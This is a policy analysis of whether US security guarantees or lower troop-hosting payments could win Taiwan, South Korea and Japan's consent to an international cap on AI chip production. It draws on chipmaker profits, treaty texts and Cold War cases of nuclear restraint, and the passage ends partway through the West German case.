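# US security guarantees as the price of allied consent to an AI chip production cap

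## What would be exchanged, and who would have to agree?

An AI chip cap is an agreed limit on the number of AI accelerators, or the total computing power, that the world's factories may produce in a given period. AI accelerators are the chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. Much of the industry that makes them is in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which all depend on the United States for their defence. An ally could therefore agree to limit its chip output in exchange for a stronger US commitment to defend it. The United States could, for example, offer an open promise to fight for Taiwan, closer nuclear protection for South Korea and Japan, lower charges for the US troops based in those two countries, weapons, or access to American AI. As of December 2026, no government has proposed such a trade.

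### What a cap would limit

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, and very few companies can make them. People who want international limits on AI development therefore tend to propose controlling the hardware. Most of their proposals govern how states use chips. Governments would declare their data centres, inspectors would monitor the machines, and nobody would train a model above an agreed size. A production cap acts earlier, by limiting how many chips are made.

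*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long a pause between the United States and China could hold, gives a reason to cap chip production. In its scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Computing power keeps growing during the pause even if both sides comply. A side that then decides to cheat in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the outset, even though the capability gap is the same. Making fewer new chips would slow that growth and allow a longer warning.

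A ceiling also needs a unit. If negotiators counted chips, manufacturers could make fewer, more powerful ones, so a ceiling on total computing power would probably be harder to evade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides a usable unit in its draft treaty, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, or 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip five times as fast would use up five units. The draft also gives a score that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits (989 × 16 is 15,824), which lets inspectors compare chips whose makers quote speeds at different precisions. The paper applies the unit to clusters of chips and does not specify how to measure an annual production limit.

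### Who could block one

An AI accelerator is made in stages, each with very few suppliers. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the logic chip that does the calculating. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic chip fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging then joins the logic chip and memory into one unit.

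*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, lists the companies that AI chip production depends on. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates packaging, where no rival matches its scale or yield. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Scher and colleagues (2025) put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips for accelerators at around 90 percent and reported that most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run.

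Japan supplies materials and equipment further upstream. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register covering a long list of manufacturing inputs, including photoresists (light-sensitive coatings used in lithography) and the blanks for EUV masks. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Hoya are leading makers of these materials, and Tokyo Electron is one of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment.

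These producers do not all have the same power over a cap. Every accelerator needs both logic and memory, so a firm ceiling on either would limit the total. Taiwan could in principle cap nearly all production outside China by itself, but a ceiling there alone would give TSMC's customers a reason to go elsewhere, first of all to Samsung, which also runs a foundry for advanced logic. Equipment makers would affect output more slowly. If ASML or Tokyo Electron stopped shipping machines, expansion would stall, but existing factories would go on producing at least until they needed parts and service. Judging from the structure of the supply chain, a lasting cap seems to need Taipei's consent most and Seoul's nearly as much, along with agreement from The Hague and Tokyo to keep new capacity from being built outside the cap.

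New chip manufacturing capacity takes years to build, which favours the present producers. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. Buyers could not quickly replace a manufacturer that refused to keep producing under a cap, or get round a cap that the main producers had accepted.

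Allied governments would have to consent, because they would sign the agreement and impose it on their companies. Taiwan's government has considered restricting TSMC to a comparable extent. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reports that officials weighed an "N-2" rule, which would let TSMC use abroad only processes at least two generations behind its newest. They worried that the company's expansion in the United States would dilute Taiwan's lead. This suggests that the government thinks it can direct TSMC on strategic questions. It is much weaker evidence that the government would accept a cap, which would hold back the domestic industry that the N-2 rule would protect.

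### Two proposals with production caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues, would cap it. In the regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes, which builds on Scher and colleagues, authorities track new chips to ensure that only monitored data centres receive them. A manufacturer subject only to this tracking can still sell as many chips as those data centres will buy, so tracking is a lighter demand than a cap.

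Al Ramiah and colleagues want the producing states to run the cap themselves. Governments (such as those of the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would assign quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate them through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". One model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate need. Another is OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. Governments could raise or lower the chip quotas as risks, demand or stockpiles changed.

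Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Each manufacturer would log every batch of wafers on a tamper-proof digital ledger, and national regulators and international inspectors would check the entries against factory output and shipping data.

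Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start instead from the two largest AI powers. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and keeps every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chips from the fabrication of memory and logic through packaging and testing to installation. Any plant that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible.

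Under the seventh paragraph of that article, the coalition's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The cap is therefore optional in this design, held in reserve to back up the tracking. The limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. They are meant to keep any country from accumulating enough capacity to quit the agreement and build a superintelligence before the others could react.

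In a producers' alliance, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would help set the quotas. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, they would accept limits on their own factories set by an Executive Council, which acts by consensus and at first has only the United States and China as members. States with particular leverage over AI may join the council later. Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state, would join the agreement through a side arrangement. The United States and China would also both have to approve sales of AI chipmaking equipment between members, which are the ordinary business of ASML and Tokyo Electron.

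A departing state would also have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. Taiwan would lose the factories on which much of its economy rests. Terms like these would probably lead allies to ask for more in return for their consent.

Neither proposal specifies what security benefits the producers would receive. Scher and colleagues come closest, in one sentence that suggests encouraging states to join by offering benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure". They add that economic sanctions may serve where stronger incentives are needed. Their draft treaty has no article on defending members from attack, though a detailed article on coercion lets members respond to forbidden AI development with trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against AI hardware. The treaty's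 main inducement is that members may keep making and owning AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would by default refuse to sell outsiders chips or the equipment to make them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on money and market access. They cite the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix for chipmakers. Such subsidies would compensate companies, but they would not address the concerns of a government that fears an invasion or regards its chip industry as part of its protection against one. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which include the question of consent.

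### What Washington has already promised

How much more the United States could offer each partner depends on what it has already promised. A security guarantee commits one state to defend another state if that state is attacked. A security assurance is a weaker promise to respect or support another state's security, without a duty to fight for it. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already have guarantees, while Taiwan has only assurances.

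| Partner | Text | What it provides if an attack comes | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Mutual Defense Treaty, 1953 | Each party "would act to meet the common danger" under its constitutional processes | One year's notice |
| Japan | Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security, 1960 | The same formula, for attacks on either party in territories under Japan's administration | One year's notice |
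| Netherlands | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | An attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each takes "such action as it deems necessary" | One year's notice |
| Taiwan | Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | The president informs Congress of the danger, and the two decide on "appropriate action" | Congress can amend or repeal it |
| Taiwan | Six Assurances, 1982 | Nothing | A president can drop them |

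Even the guarantees leave Washington some choice in how to respond to an attack. In the treaties with South Korea and Japan, each party recognises that an armed attack in the area covered would endanger its own peace and safety, but neither treaty requires armed force in response. The North Atlantic Treaty mentions armed force as one of the actions a member might take. Much of the strength of these commitments comes from outside their wording. The Korean and Japanese treaties let the United States base forces on allied soil, so an attacker would risk killing Americans on the first day.

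Extended deterrence is a country's use of its own forces, including nuclear ones, to deter attacks on an ally. None of the three treaties mentions nuclear weapons. The nuclear protection depends on statements by American leaders, consultations and the forces themselves, so a president can strengthen or weaken it without changing a treaty.

Taiwan once had a guarantee too, under a 1954 mutual defence treaty. The United States ended it on a year's notice when it recognised the People's Republic of China in 1979, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act a few months later. The act declares that any attempt to determine Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means would be "of grave concern to the United States". It provides for the supply of defensive arms and makes it American policy to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but it does not oblige the United States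 to use that capacity.

The Reagan administration gave Taipei the Six Assurances in 1982, while it was negotiating with Beijing over arms sales to Taiwan. It said it had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act, and had not changed its position on sovereignty over the island. It also said it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate. None of the six assurances deals with defending Taiwan, which is consistent with strategic ambiguity, the US practice of not saying whether it would fight for the island.

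The United States therefore has more to offer some allies than others. The Netherlands already has about as firm a commitment as the United States gives anyone. South Korea and Japan already have a guarantee but could ask for better terms, mainly on nuclear protection and on what they pay for American troops. Taiwan, whose consent matters most to a cap, has the weakest commitment and the most to gain from a stronger one. A stronger commitment to Taiwan would also be the riskiest for Washington to make, because China claims the island.

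### Where the idea stands

An American president would first have to want the cap, and in September 2026 President Trump made clear that he did not want even a general slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly agreed, and Altman had said that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it so "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did allow that some guardrails were possible. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him the next day describing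 a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy.

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that the push for a slowdown also met resistance abroad, where Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy and European governments said halting AI was not an option. All of these reactions were to a broad call for slower development, and a production cap in exchange for defence commitments is a narrower and more unusual request. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the risk. The trade remains hypothetical until an American president accepts that the risk is serious.

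## What would a cap cost the producers, and could lower troop payments cover it?

A production cap would require US allies to restrain their chipmakers during a record boom. In return, the United States could let South Korea and Japan pay less towards the American troops they host. This would be one of the simplest concessions, since it involves only money. However, South Korea's payments are tiny compared with what its chipmakers earn, and Taiwan makes no such payments.

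### What the chipmakers earn

TSMC made a record net profit in the third quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to strong demand for AI. Zheng's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) reports revenue of $46.7 billion, up 41 percent from a year earlier, and an operating margin of 58.7 percent. High-performance computing made up 68 percent of revenue, but that category overstates AI's share because it includes ordinary server processors and networking chips. TSMC said accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, and that share has probably risen since.

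The memory makers earn even more. SK Hynix had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the same quarter, on a margin of 80 percent (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion of the company's 107.4 trillion won in operating profit (Xinhua 2026, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*). Both figures include products other than HBM, but most of Samsung's chip profit must come from memory, which accounted for 140.7 trillion of the division's 147.1 trillion won in sales (Park 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*).

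Their national economies now depend heavily on these companies. Chips made up 51.8 percent of South Korea's exports in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Exports equal about half of the economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). At November's pace, chip exports are worth roughly a quarter of the country's output, but they contribute less than that because export values include imported materials.

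Two categories of technology goods made up 83 percent of Taiwan's October exports, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Integrated circuits came to $31.2 billion, about a third of the total (Ho, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*). Computing, communications and audio-visual equipment came to $47.6 billion, including the servers that Taiwanese companies build around AI accelerators. A cap could therefore reduce Taiwan's exports of servers as well as chips.

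Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, and by 6.51 percent in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forecasts 12.34 percent for 2026 and finds the gains concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). If that industry slowed, the rest of the economy might not make up for it.

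### Compared with what?

A producer's loss from a cap depends on what it would have earned without one. Suppose a company's accelerator revenue would have grown by 41 percent a year, TSMC's recent company-wide rate, and that prices stay the same. A freeze at today's output would keep revenue flat, leaving it 29 percent below the no-cap level after one year and 50 percent below after two. If the cap let output grow by 20 percent a year, first-year revenue would be 15 percent below the no-cap level. If it cut output by 10 percent, revenue would be 36 percent below.

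Washington could truthfully say that a freeze would not reduce allies' current income, but allies would probably count the lost growth as a cost because their companies are already investing in it. TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and Zheng reports that its capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. A freeze would leave some of those plants with little to make.

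The cost to producers also depends on the unit used for the cap. New chips do more computing than old ones, so a freeze on total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, would require manufacturers to make fewer chips every year. If the computing power of each chip doubled in two years, the number of chips made would have to fall by half over the same period. Designers might pay more for each chip, but TSMC would need fewer production lines.

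### How a smaller output can earn more

A cap need not lower revenue, because scarcity raises prices. How far they rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1 percent. If e is constant, the quantity sold is Q = A × P^(−e), where P is the price and A is the size of the market. Solving for price gives P = (A/Q)^(1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to Q^(1−1/e). If e is below 1, the exponent is negative and revenue rises as output falls.

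| Elasticity (e) | Price after a 10% cut in output | Revenue after a 10% cut in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 23% | up 11% |
| 1 | up 11% | unchanged |
| 2 | up 5% | down 5% |

The effect on profit also depends on costs. SK Hynix makes about 80 won of operating profit on every 100 won of sales. With e = 2, a 10 percent cut in output would reduce those sales to about 95 won. If costs fell in line with output, from 20 won to 18, profit would drop by about 4 percent. But much of the cost of a chip factory is equipment the company has already bought. If costs stayed at 20 won, profit would drop by about 6 percent. With e = 0.5, profit would rise by at least 14 percent.

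The shortage of 2026 suggests that e is low for small, sudden changes. Park (2026) reports in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, and that Korean makers can now earn more from the same number of chips. C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, said in October that customers were still raising their orders although supply fell far short of demand. Because growing demand would have pushed prices up anyway, the price rise doesn't measure e. Over several years buyers would also adapt, for example by writing more efficient software or turning to manufacturers outside the cap, so a cap would be less likely to pay for itself the longer it lasted.

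The cost to producers also depends on the rest of the agreement. A producers' alliance that only limited supply would work much like OPEC, and its members might profit. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs, which would remove one of the main reasons to buy accelerators. Companies that couldn't use more chips would not bid up the price of the few on sale. Stricter limits on using AI chips therefore weaken the case that scarcity would compensate the producers.

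The memory makers could offset their losses from a cap more easily than TSMC could. SK Hynix and Samsung can move some production from HBM to ordinary memory, which is also scarce, in part because they have devoted so much capacity to HBM. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Making more ordinary memory would lower its price, but the switch could still offset much of the loss for a few years. TSMC could make more processors for phones and personal computers, but smartphones account for only 21 percent of its revenue.

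### Who would keep the higher price

The gain from scarcity goes to whoever holds the right to the scarce product. Nvidia buys the parts of an accelerator from TSMC and the memory makers and sells the finished product. If governments gave production quotas to the foundries, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, designers would have to compete for TSMC's limited capacity, and TSMC could charge them more. If governments instead gave each designer the right to have a set number of chips made, Nvidia could keep most of the gain. A government that auctioned the rights would collect the money.

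Japan accepted a similar restriction in 1981, when it agreed under American pressure to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States. The Japanese government divided the quota among the country's carmakers, which raised their American prices and kept much of the increase. American car buyers therefore helped pay for the limit, and customers of AI companies might do the same under a chip cap.

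Existing contracts could delay any such gain. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK Hynix's record quarter ...* (Hsiao, 2026) describes this as a break, for now, from the industry's cycle of boom and bust. If the agreements fix prices, those customers, rather than SK Hynix, would benefit from a new shortage until the agreements expire. A cap that enriched Nvidia at SK Hynix's expense would be hard to defend in South Korea.

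### Losses that revenue leaves out

Higher prices would benefit shareholders, many of them foreign, but not the people who had hoped to build, equip or work in the factories that a cap made unnecessary. In Taiwan those losses would extend well beyond TSMC. Taiwan's machinery exports rose 35.5 percent in the year to October 2026, which Ho attributes mainly to chipmakers' demand for equipment.

Quotas would also tend to fix each company's place in the market. If governments based them on present output, TSMC and SK Hynix would keep their leads by law. Samsung would have little chance to win AI customers from TSMC. Rapidus, a Japanese foundry with heavy government subsidies, aims to start mass production in 2027 and has no past output to base a quota on. Tokyo might therefore object to terms that Taipei could accept.

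It is harder to put a dollar figure on lost know-how. Engineers learn to make a new process reliable by running large numbers of wafers through it, and the revenue from one generation of chips pays for developing the next. Under a cap, TSMC's engineers would have fewer wafers to learn from, while Chinese manufacturers outside it would keep learning. Producers might never regain the skills and factories they lost.

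### What South Korea and Japan pay for American troops

Host-nation support is what an ally pays towards the cost of US forces on its soil. About 28,500 American troops are in South Korea. Under a 1966 agreement, South Korea provides the land for their bases and the United States pays for everything else. Since 1991, the two governments have made temporary exceptions, called Special Measures Agreements, under which South Korea also pays for Korean base workers' wages, construction and logistics. Diplomats negotiate the first year's total and a formula for raising it later. South Korea's National Assembly has to approve each agreement, but an American president can conclude one without a vote in Congress.

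These talks were routine until 2019, when the first Trump administration asked Seoul for about $5 billion a year, roughly five times what it was paying. Seoul offered an increase of about 13 percent, and Trump turned it down. The previous agreement had expired, and in April 2020 the US command put some 4,000 Korean employees on unpaid leave. The two sides settled only in 2021, under President Biden, on an increase of 13.9 percent, close to Seoul's offer a year before. The demand caused much resentment in South Korea and raised little money.

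South Korea then tried to protect itself from a repeat. It reached its current agreement in October 2024, a month before the American election and more than a year before the old one expired. The agreement covers 2026 to 2030. South Korea pays 1.52 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) in 2026, and the payment then rises with consumer prices, by at most 5 percent a year.

Japan has contributed to the cost of US forces stationed there since 1978, according to Zhang (2026) in *涨至三倍 美国要求日本多掏驻日美军经费*. It pays for electricity, water and gas on the bases, building upkeep and the wages of Japanese employees, and it usually renews the terms every five years. The current agreement provides 1,055 billion yen over five years and runs until March 2027, according to *U.S. Seen Demanding Tripling of Japan's Host Nation Support* (2026), a Jiji news agency report. That is about 211 billion yen, or $1.3 billion,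 a year.

Washington now wants Japan to pay more than 3 trillion yen over the next five years towards the cost of hosting US troops. Tokyo is considering about 1.5 trillion, and a diplomatic source quoted in Japan Today's *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years* said the American figure "would be difficult to accept". A source told Jiji that exchange rates alone would raise the bill to about one and a half times its previous level, so Tokyo's figure may do little more than preserve the dollar value of its payments. The governments hoped to agree by the end of 2026, but on 1 December Jiji reported in *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministers' Meeting to Be Postponed* (2026) that the US defence secretary would probably not visit Tokyo on 8 December as planned.

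In the last round of troop-funding talks, Japan put off serious negotiation until Trump had left office. Da (2026), in *US demand of troop funding exposes Tokyo's anxiety*, points out that Japan cannot do so again because Trump has two more years in office. Da wrote in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in playing up quarrels between the allies, but the current agreement does expire long before Trump's term ends.

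### Setting the payments against the losses

The table assumes that the United States would give up all these payments and that a cap would cost each industry a tenth of its operating profit. It also assumes that, without a cap, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division would keep earning at their rate in the third quarter of 2026. For Japan, it uses the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, which earned about 700 billion yen in the year to March 2025.

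| Ally | Payment for US troops, per year | A tenth of annual operating profit | Share of that loss that full relief would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.52 trillion won ($1.1 billion) | 76 trillion won ($57 billion), SK Hynix and Samsung chips | 2% |
| Japan | 211 billion yen ($1.3 billion) | 70 billion yen ($0.4 billion), Tokyo Electron | About 300% |
| Taiwan | None | $11 billion, TSMC | None |

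The two Korean companies earned as much in about 18 hours as South Korea will pay for American troops in the whole of 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a cap on accelerators would restrict only HBM, not other memory. But even if HBM brought in only a tenth of the profit, losing a tenth of that would cost five times the troop payments. At a corporate tax rate of about 25 percent, a 76-trillion-won fall in profits would also cost the government itself up to 19 trillion won in tax, more than twelve times what it would save. South Korea would have far more to gain from a favourable quota, or from a rule that let its memory makers keep the higher prices, than from lower troop payments.

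Japan is different because it pays more for US troops and its companies are further up the supply chain. Full relief from those payments would equal about 30 percent of Tokyo Electron's profit in that year. The company has probably earned more since then, and the makers of photoresists and other materials would lose income too. More importantly, toolmakers depend on chip factories expanding. If that stopped, the factories would order machines only to replace or upgrade old ones, and Tokyo Electron's sales could fall by much more than a tenth. Relief might cover Japan's losses from a mild cap, but probably not from a freeze.

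### Could the concession still matter as a signal?

Giving up both payments would cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year, little enough that allies might see it as only a gesture. It could still help politically. Voters in both countries know about these payments, and the demands of 2019 left many Koreans with the impression that Washington regarded its troops as a service for hire. An American president who dropped the demand for 3 trillion yen, or promised Seoul not to reopen its agreement before 2030, would remove a source of friction. Allied leaders could defend a cap more easily at home if they had something visible to show for it.

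The signal may not be strong. Many in Tokyo would see the dropping of a demand that Washington had just made as a return to normal, and a later president could make the demand again. Relief would also go against current American policy, which is to have allies pay more. Jiji reports that the administration also wants them to raise their own defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP. A government that had spent years calling its allies free riders would find it awkward to let them stop paying.

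Lower payments could weaken the protection they were meant to confirm. Part of Japan's next contribution may go towards moving base functions underground and strengthening buildings against explosions and electromagnetic attack. If lower payments cut that work and Congress didn't pay for it, American forces in Japan would be easier to destroy in a war. A more useful concession might be to keep Japan's payments at the level Tokyo has suggested and spend them on protecting the bases.

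Taiwan has no troop payments to reduce, because the United States has had no bases there since it withdrew its last forces in 1979. Stationing troops on the island to create such payments would be a far larger step than changing cost-sharing, and Beijing would treat it as a grave provocation.

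## Have American security promises bought nuclear restraint from allies?

The United States has asked allies to give up a strategic capability before. During the Cold War it had treaties to defend South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Japan. All four took steps that could have helped them build nuclear weapons, but none built one. American protection contributed to that result. Washington promised to maintain the allies' existing protection and, with South Korea and Taiwan, also threatened to withhold things their nuclear industries needed. It never simply exchanged a new security guarantee for nuclear restraint.

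Plutonium, one of the two main materials for a bomb, forms inside the fuel of ordinary reactors. A reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel, so American officials watched closely for such plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it allows them to have civilian nuclear industries.

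### South Korea gives up a reprocessing plant

In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two US infantry divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government had expected this to keep the US force in Korea intact. Park called the news a "profound shock" and asked for a five-year delay, according to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a history of American alliances and nuclear proliferation. Nixon went ahead, and promised more military aid if Congress approved it. In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew told reporters that all US troops would leave within five years.

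That same month South Korea set up two agencies to look into weapons development, and by 1972 it had a secret nuclear weapons programme. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country had stayed the same. Lanoszka therefore concludes that Park judged the American commitment mainly by the number of troops.

By 1974 South Korea had hired a French company to design a reprocessing plant. Burr (2017), in *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I*, published the American documents on what followed. In November 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received a report that Park had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. South Korea's ambassador later argued that the French plant was too small to matter. An American official replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

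Park wanted protection he could count on for decades, and American officials knew they could not give it. In July 1975 Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff criticised a State Department plan for ignoring South Korea's "perceived need for long term nuclear guarantees and our inability to provide them". They warned that Seoul would still have reasons to want a bomb even if Washington stopped the plant.

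Washington made a smaller offer. It would support talks on a reprocessing plant that several countries in the region could share, and it would keep helping South Korea build nuclear power stations. It also considered using that help as a threat. Lodal and Elliott's *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* described draft instructions for the US embassy to warn that South Korea's own reprocessing plant could endanger a loan from the Export-Import Bank, the US export credit agency, for the country's second American-built reactor.

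South Korea refused in September 1975, and again in October, to cancel its purchase of a reprocessing plant from France. Its officials complained that Japan was buying a much larger French plant without American objections. Richard Sneider, the US ambassador, answered that Japan did not border North Korea. In November two of Kissinger's advisers proposed warning South Korea that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits (Habib and Lord, *Korean Reprocessing*, 1975). Kissinger approved stronger pressure in December. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also opposed the plant, and France was willing to accept a cancellation if its company received compensation. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976.

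Historians disagree about whether Washington also threatened the alliance itself. In a July 1975 memo published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials worried that the plant could weaken American support for defending South Korea. Sneider asked a senior Korean official whether Seoul would risk its partnership with the United States, including on security. According to a note by the British ambassador, Sneider said he had orders to tell Park that the United States would cut off economic aid and withdraw its nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a threat to break the alliance. Lanoszka found no document with an explicit threat of that kind, and points out that some of the strongest accounts rest on interviews given decades later. The evidence for the threat to reactor finance is much firmer.

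The Ford administration also tried to reassure Park. Ford told him in November 1974 that US troops would stay, and Kissinger later blocked Pentagon plans to restructure them. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but the United States had less influence on that decision than people often assume. Jang's *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* shows that the South Korean government had agreed to ratify by early March, before the United States applied serious pressure. She attributes the decisive push to Canada.

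The settlement came under strain within about a year. Jimmy Carter had promised in his campaign to withdraw American forces from South Korea, and in May 1977 he ordered them out by 1982. Park had already told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully "without making much noise". South Korea's foreign minister told legislators that the country could decide for itself about nuclear weapons if its security required it.

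Two Korean contacts suggested to Sneider that the United States should extend its nuclear umbrella to South Korea, as it had to Japan. Sneider was astonished, because the umbrella already covered South Korea. The Koreans explained that they had seen the American weapons on their soil as their protection, and those weapons might now leave with the troops. Carter eventually dropped the plan to withdraw the troops, but South Korean scientists still broke IAEA rules by doing plutonium research in the early 1980s.

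### Taiwan complies without a guarantee

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States, but President Chiang Kai-shek already expected Washington to seek better relations with Beijing. Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada that could yield at least 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. By late 1974, CIA analysts thought it could make a nuclear device in about five years.

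Taiwan's leaders wanted lasting protection from China, but the United States was preparing to reduce its protection. Washington could hardly offer a stronger guarantee while negotiating with Beijing, so it relied on pressure. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) reports that in September 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, pledged not to develop reprocessing facilities.

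Inspectors found more suspicious activity at the research reactor in 1977. The United States then demanded that Taiwan stop all work that could lead to weapons material, bring every nuclear facility under its agreement with Washington, and hand over its plutonium in return for compensation. Taiwan accepted, but in 1978 American officials discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and got Taiwan to close it. Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* documents American confrontations with Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978.

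The United States ended the defence treaty soon afterwards. In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists experimented with plutonium and began building a hot cell, a shielded room in which they could practise reprocessing. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was working for American intelligence. In January 1988 he defected to the United States and revealed what the institute was doing. Washington and the IAEA had the new facility shut down. The United States also forced Taiwan to close its research reactor by threatening to cut off its heavy water supply.

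By then Taiwan had no American guarantee, only the weaker assurances of the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances, so the United States achieved its most complete success after withdrawing the guarantee. The threat was credible because Taiwan still relied on Washington for arms and nuclear supplies. Lanoszka gives most of the credit to American intelligence, because Taiwan kept resuming forbidden work and stopped when the Americans found it.

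### West Germany signs for its own reasons

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil. Two years later, news leaked that the Eisenhower administration was considering cutting the US Army by about a third. West Germany feared that American troops would leave Europe, and in 1957 it joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in France the following year.

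The West German government then sought a share of control over NATO's nuclear weapons. Washington proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles with crews from several allied countries. Other European governments disliked the idea and the Soviet Union strongly opposed it, so the United States quietly dropped it. In 1966 it offered West Germany a seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group instead. The group let allies get information and discuss nuclear strategy, but gave them no control over the weapons.

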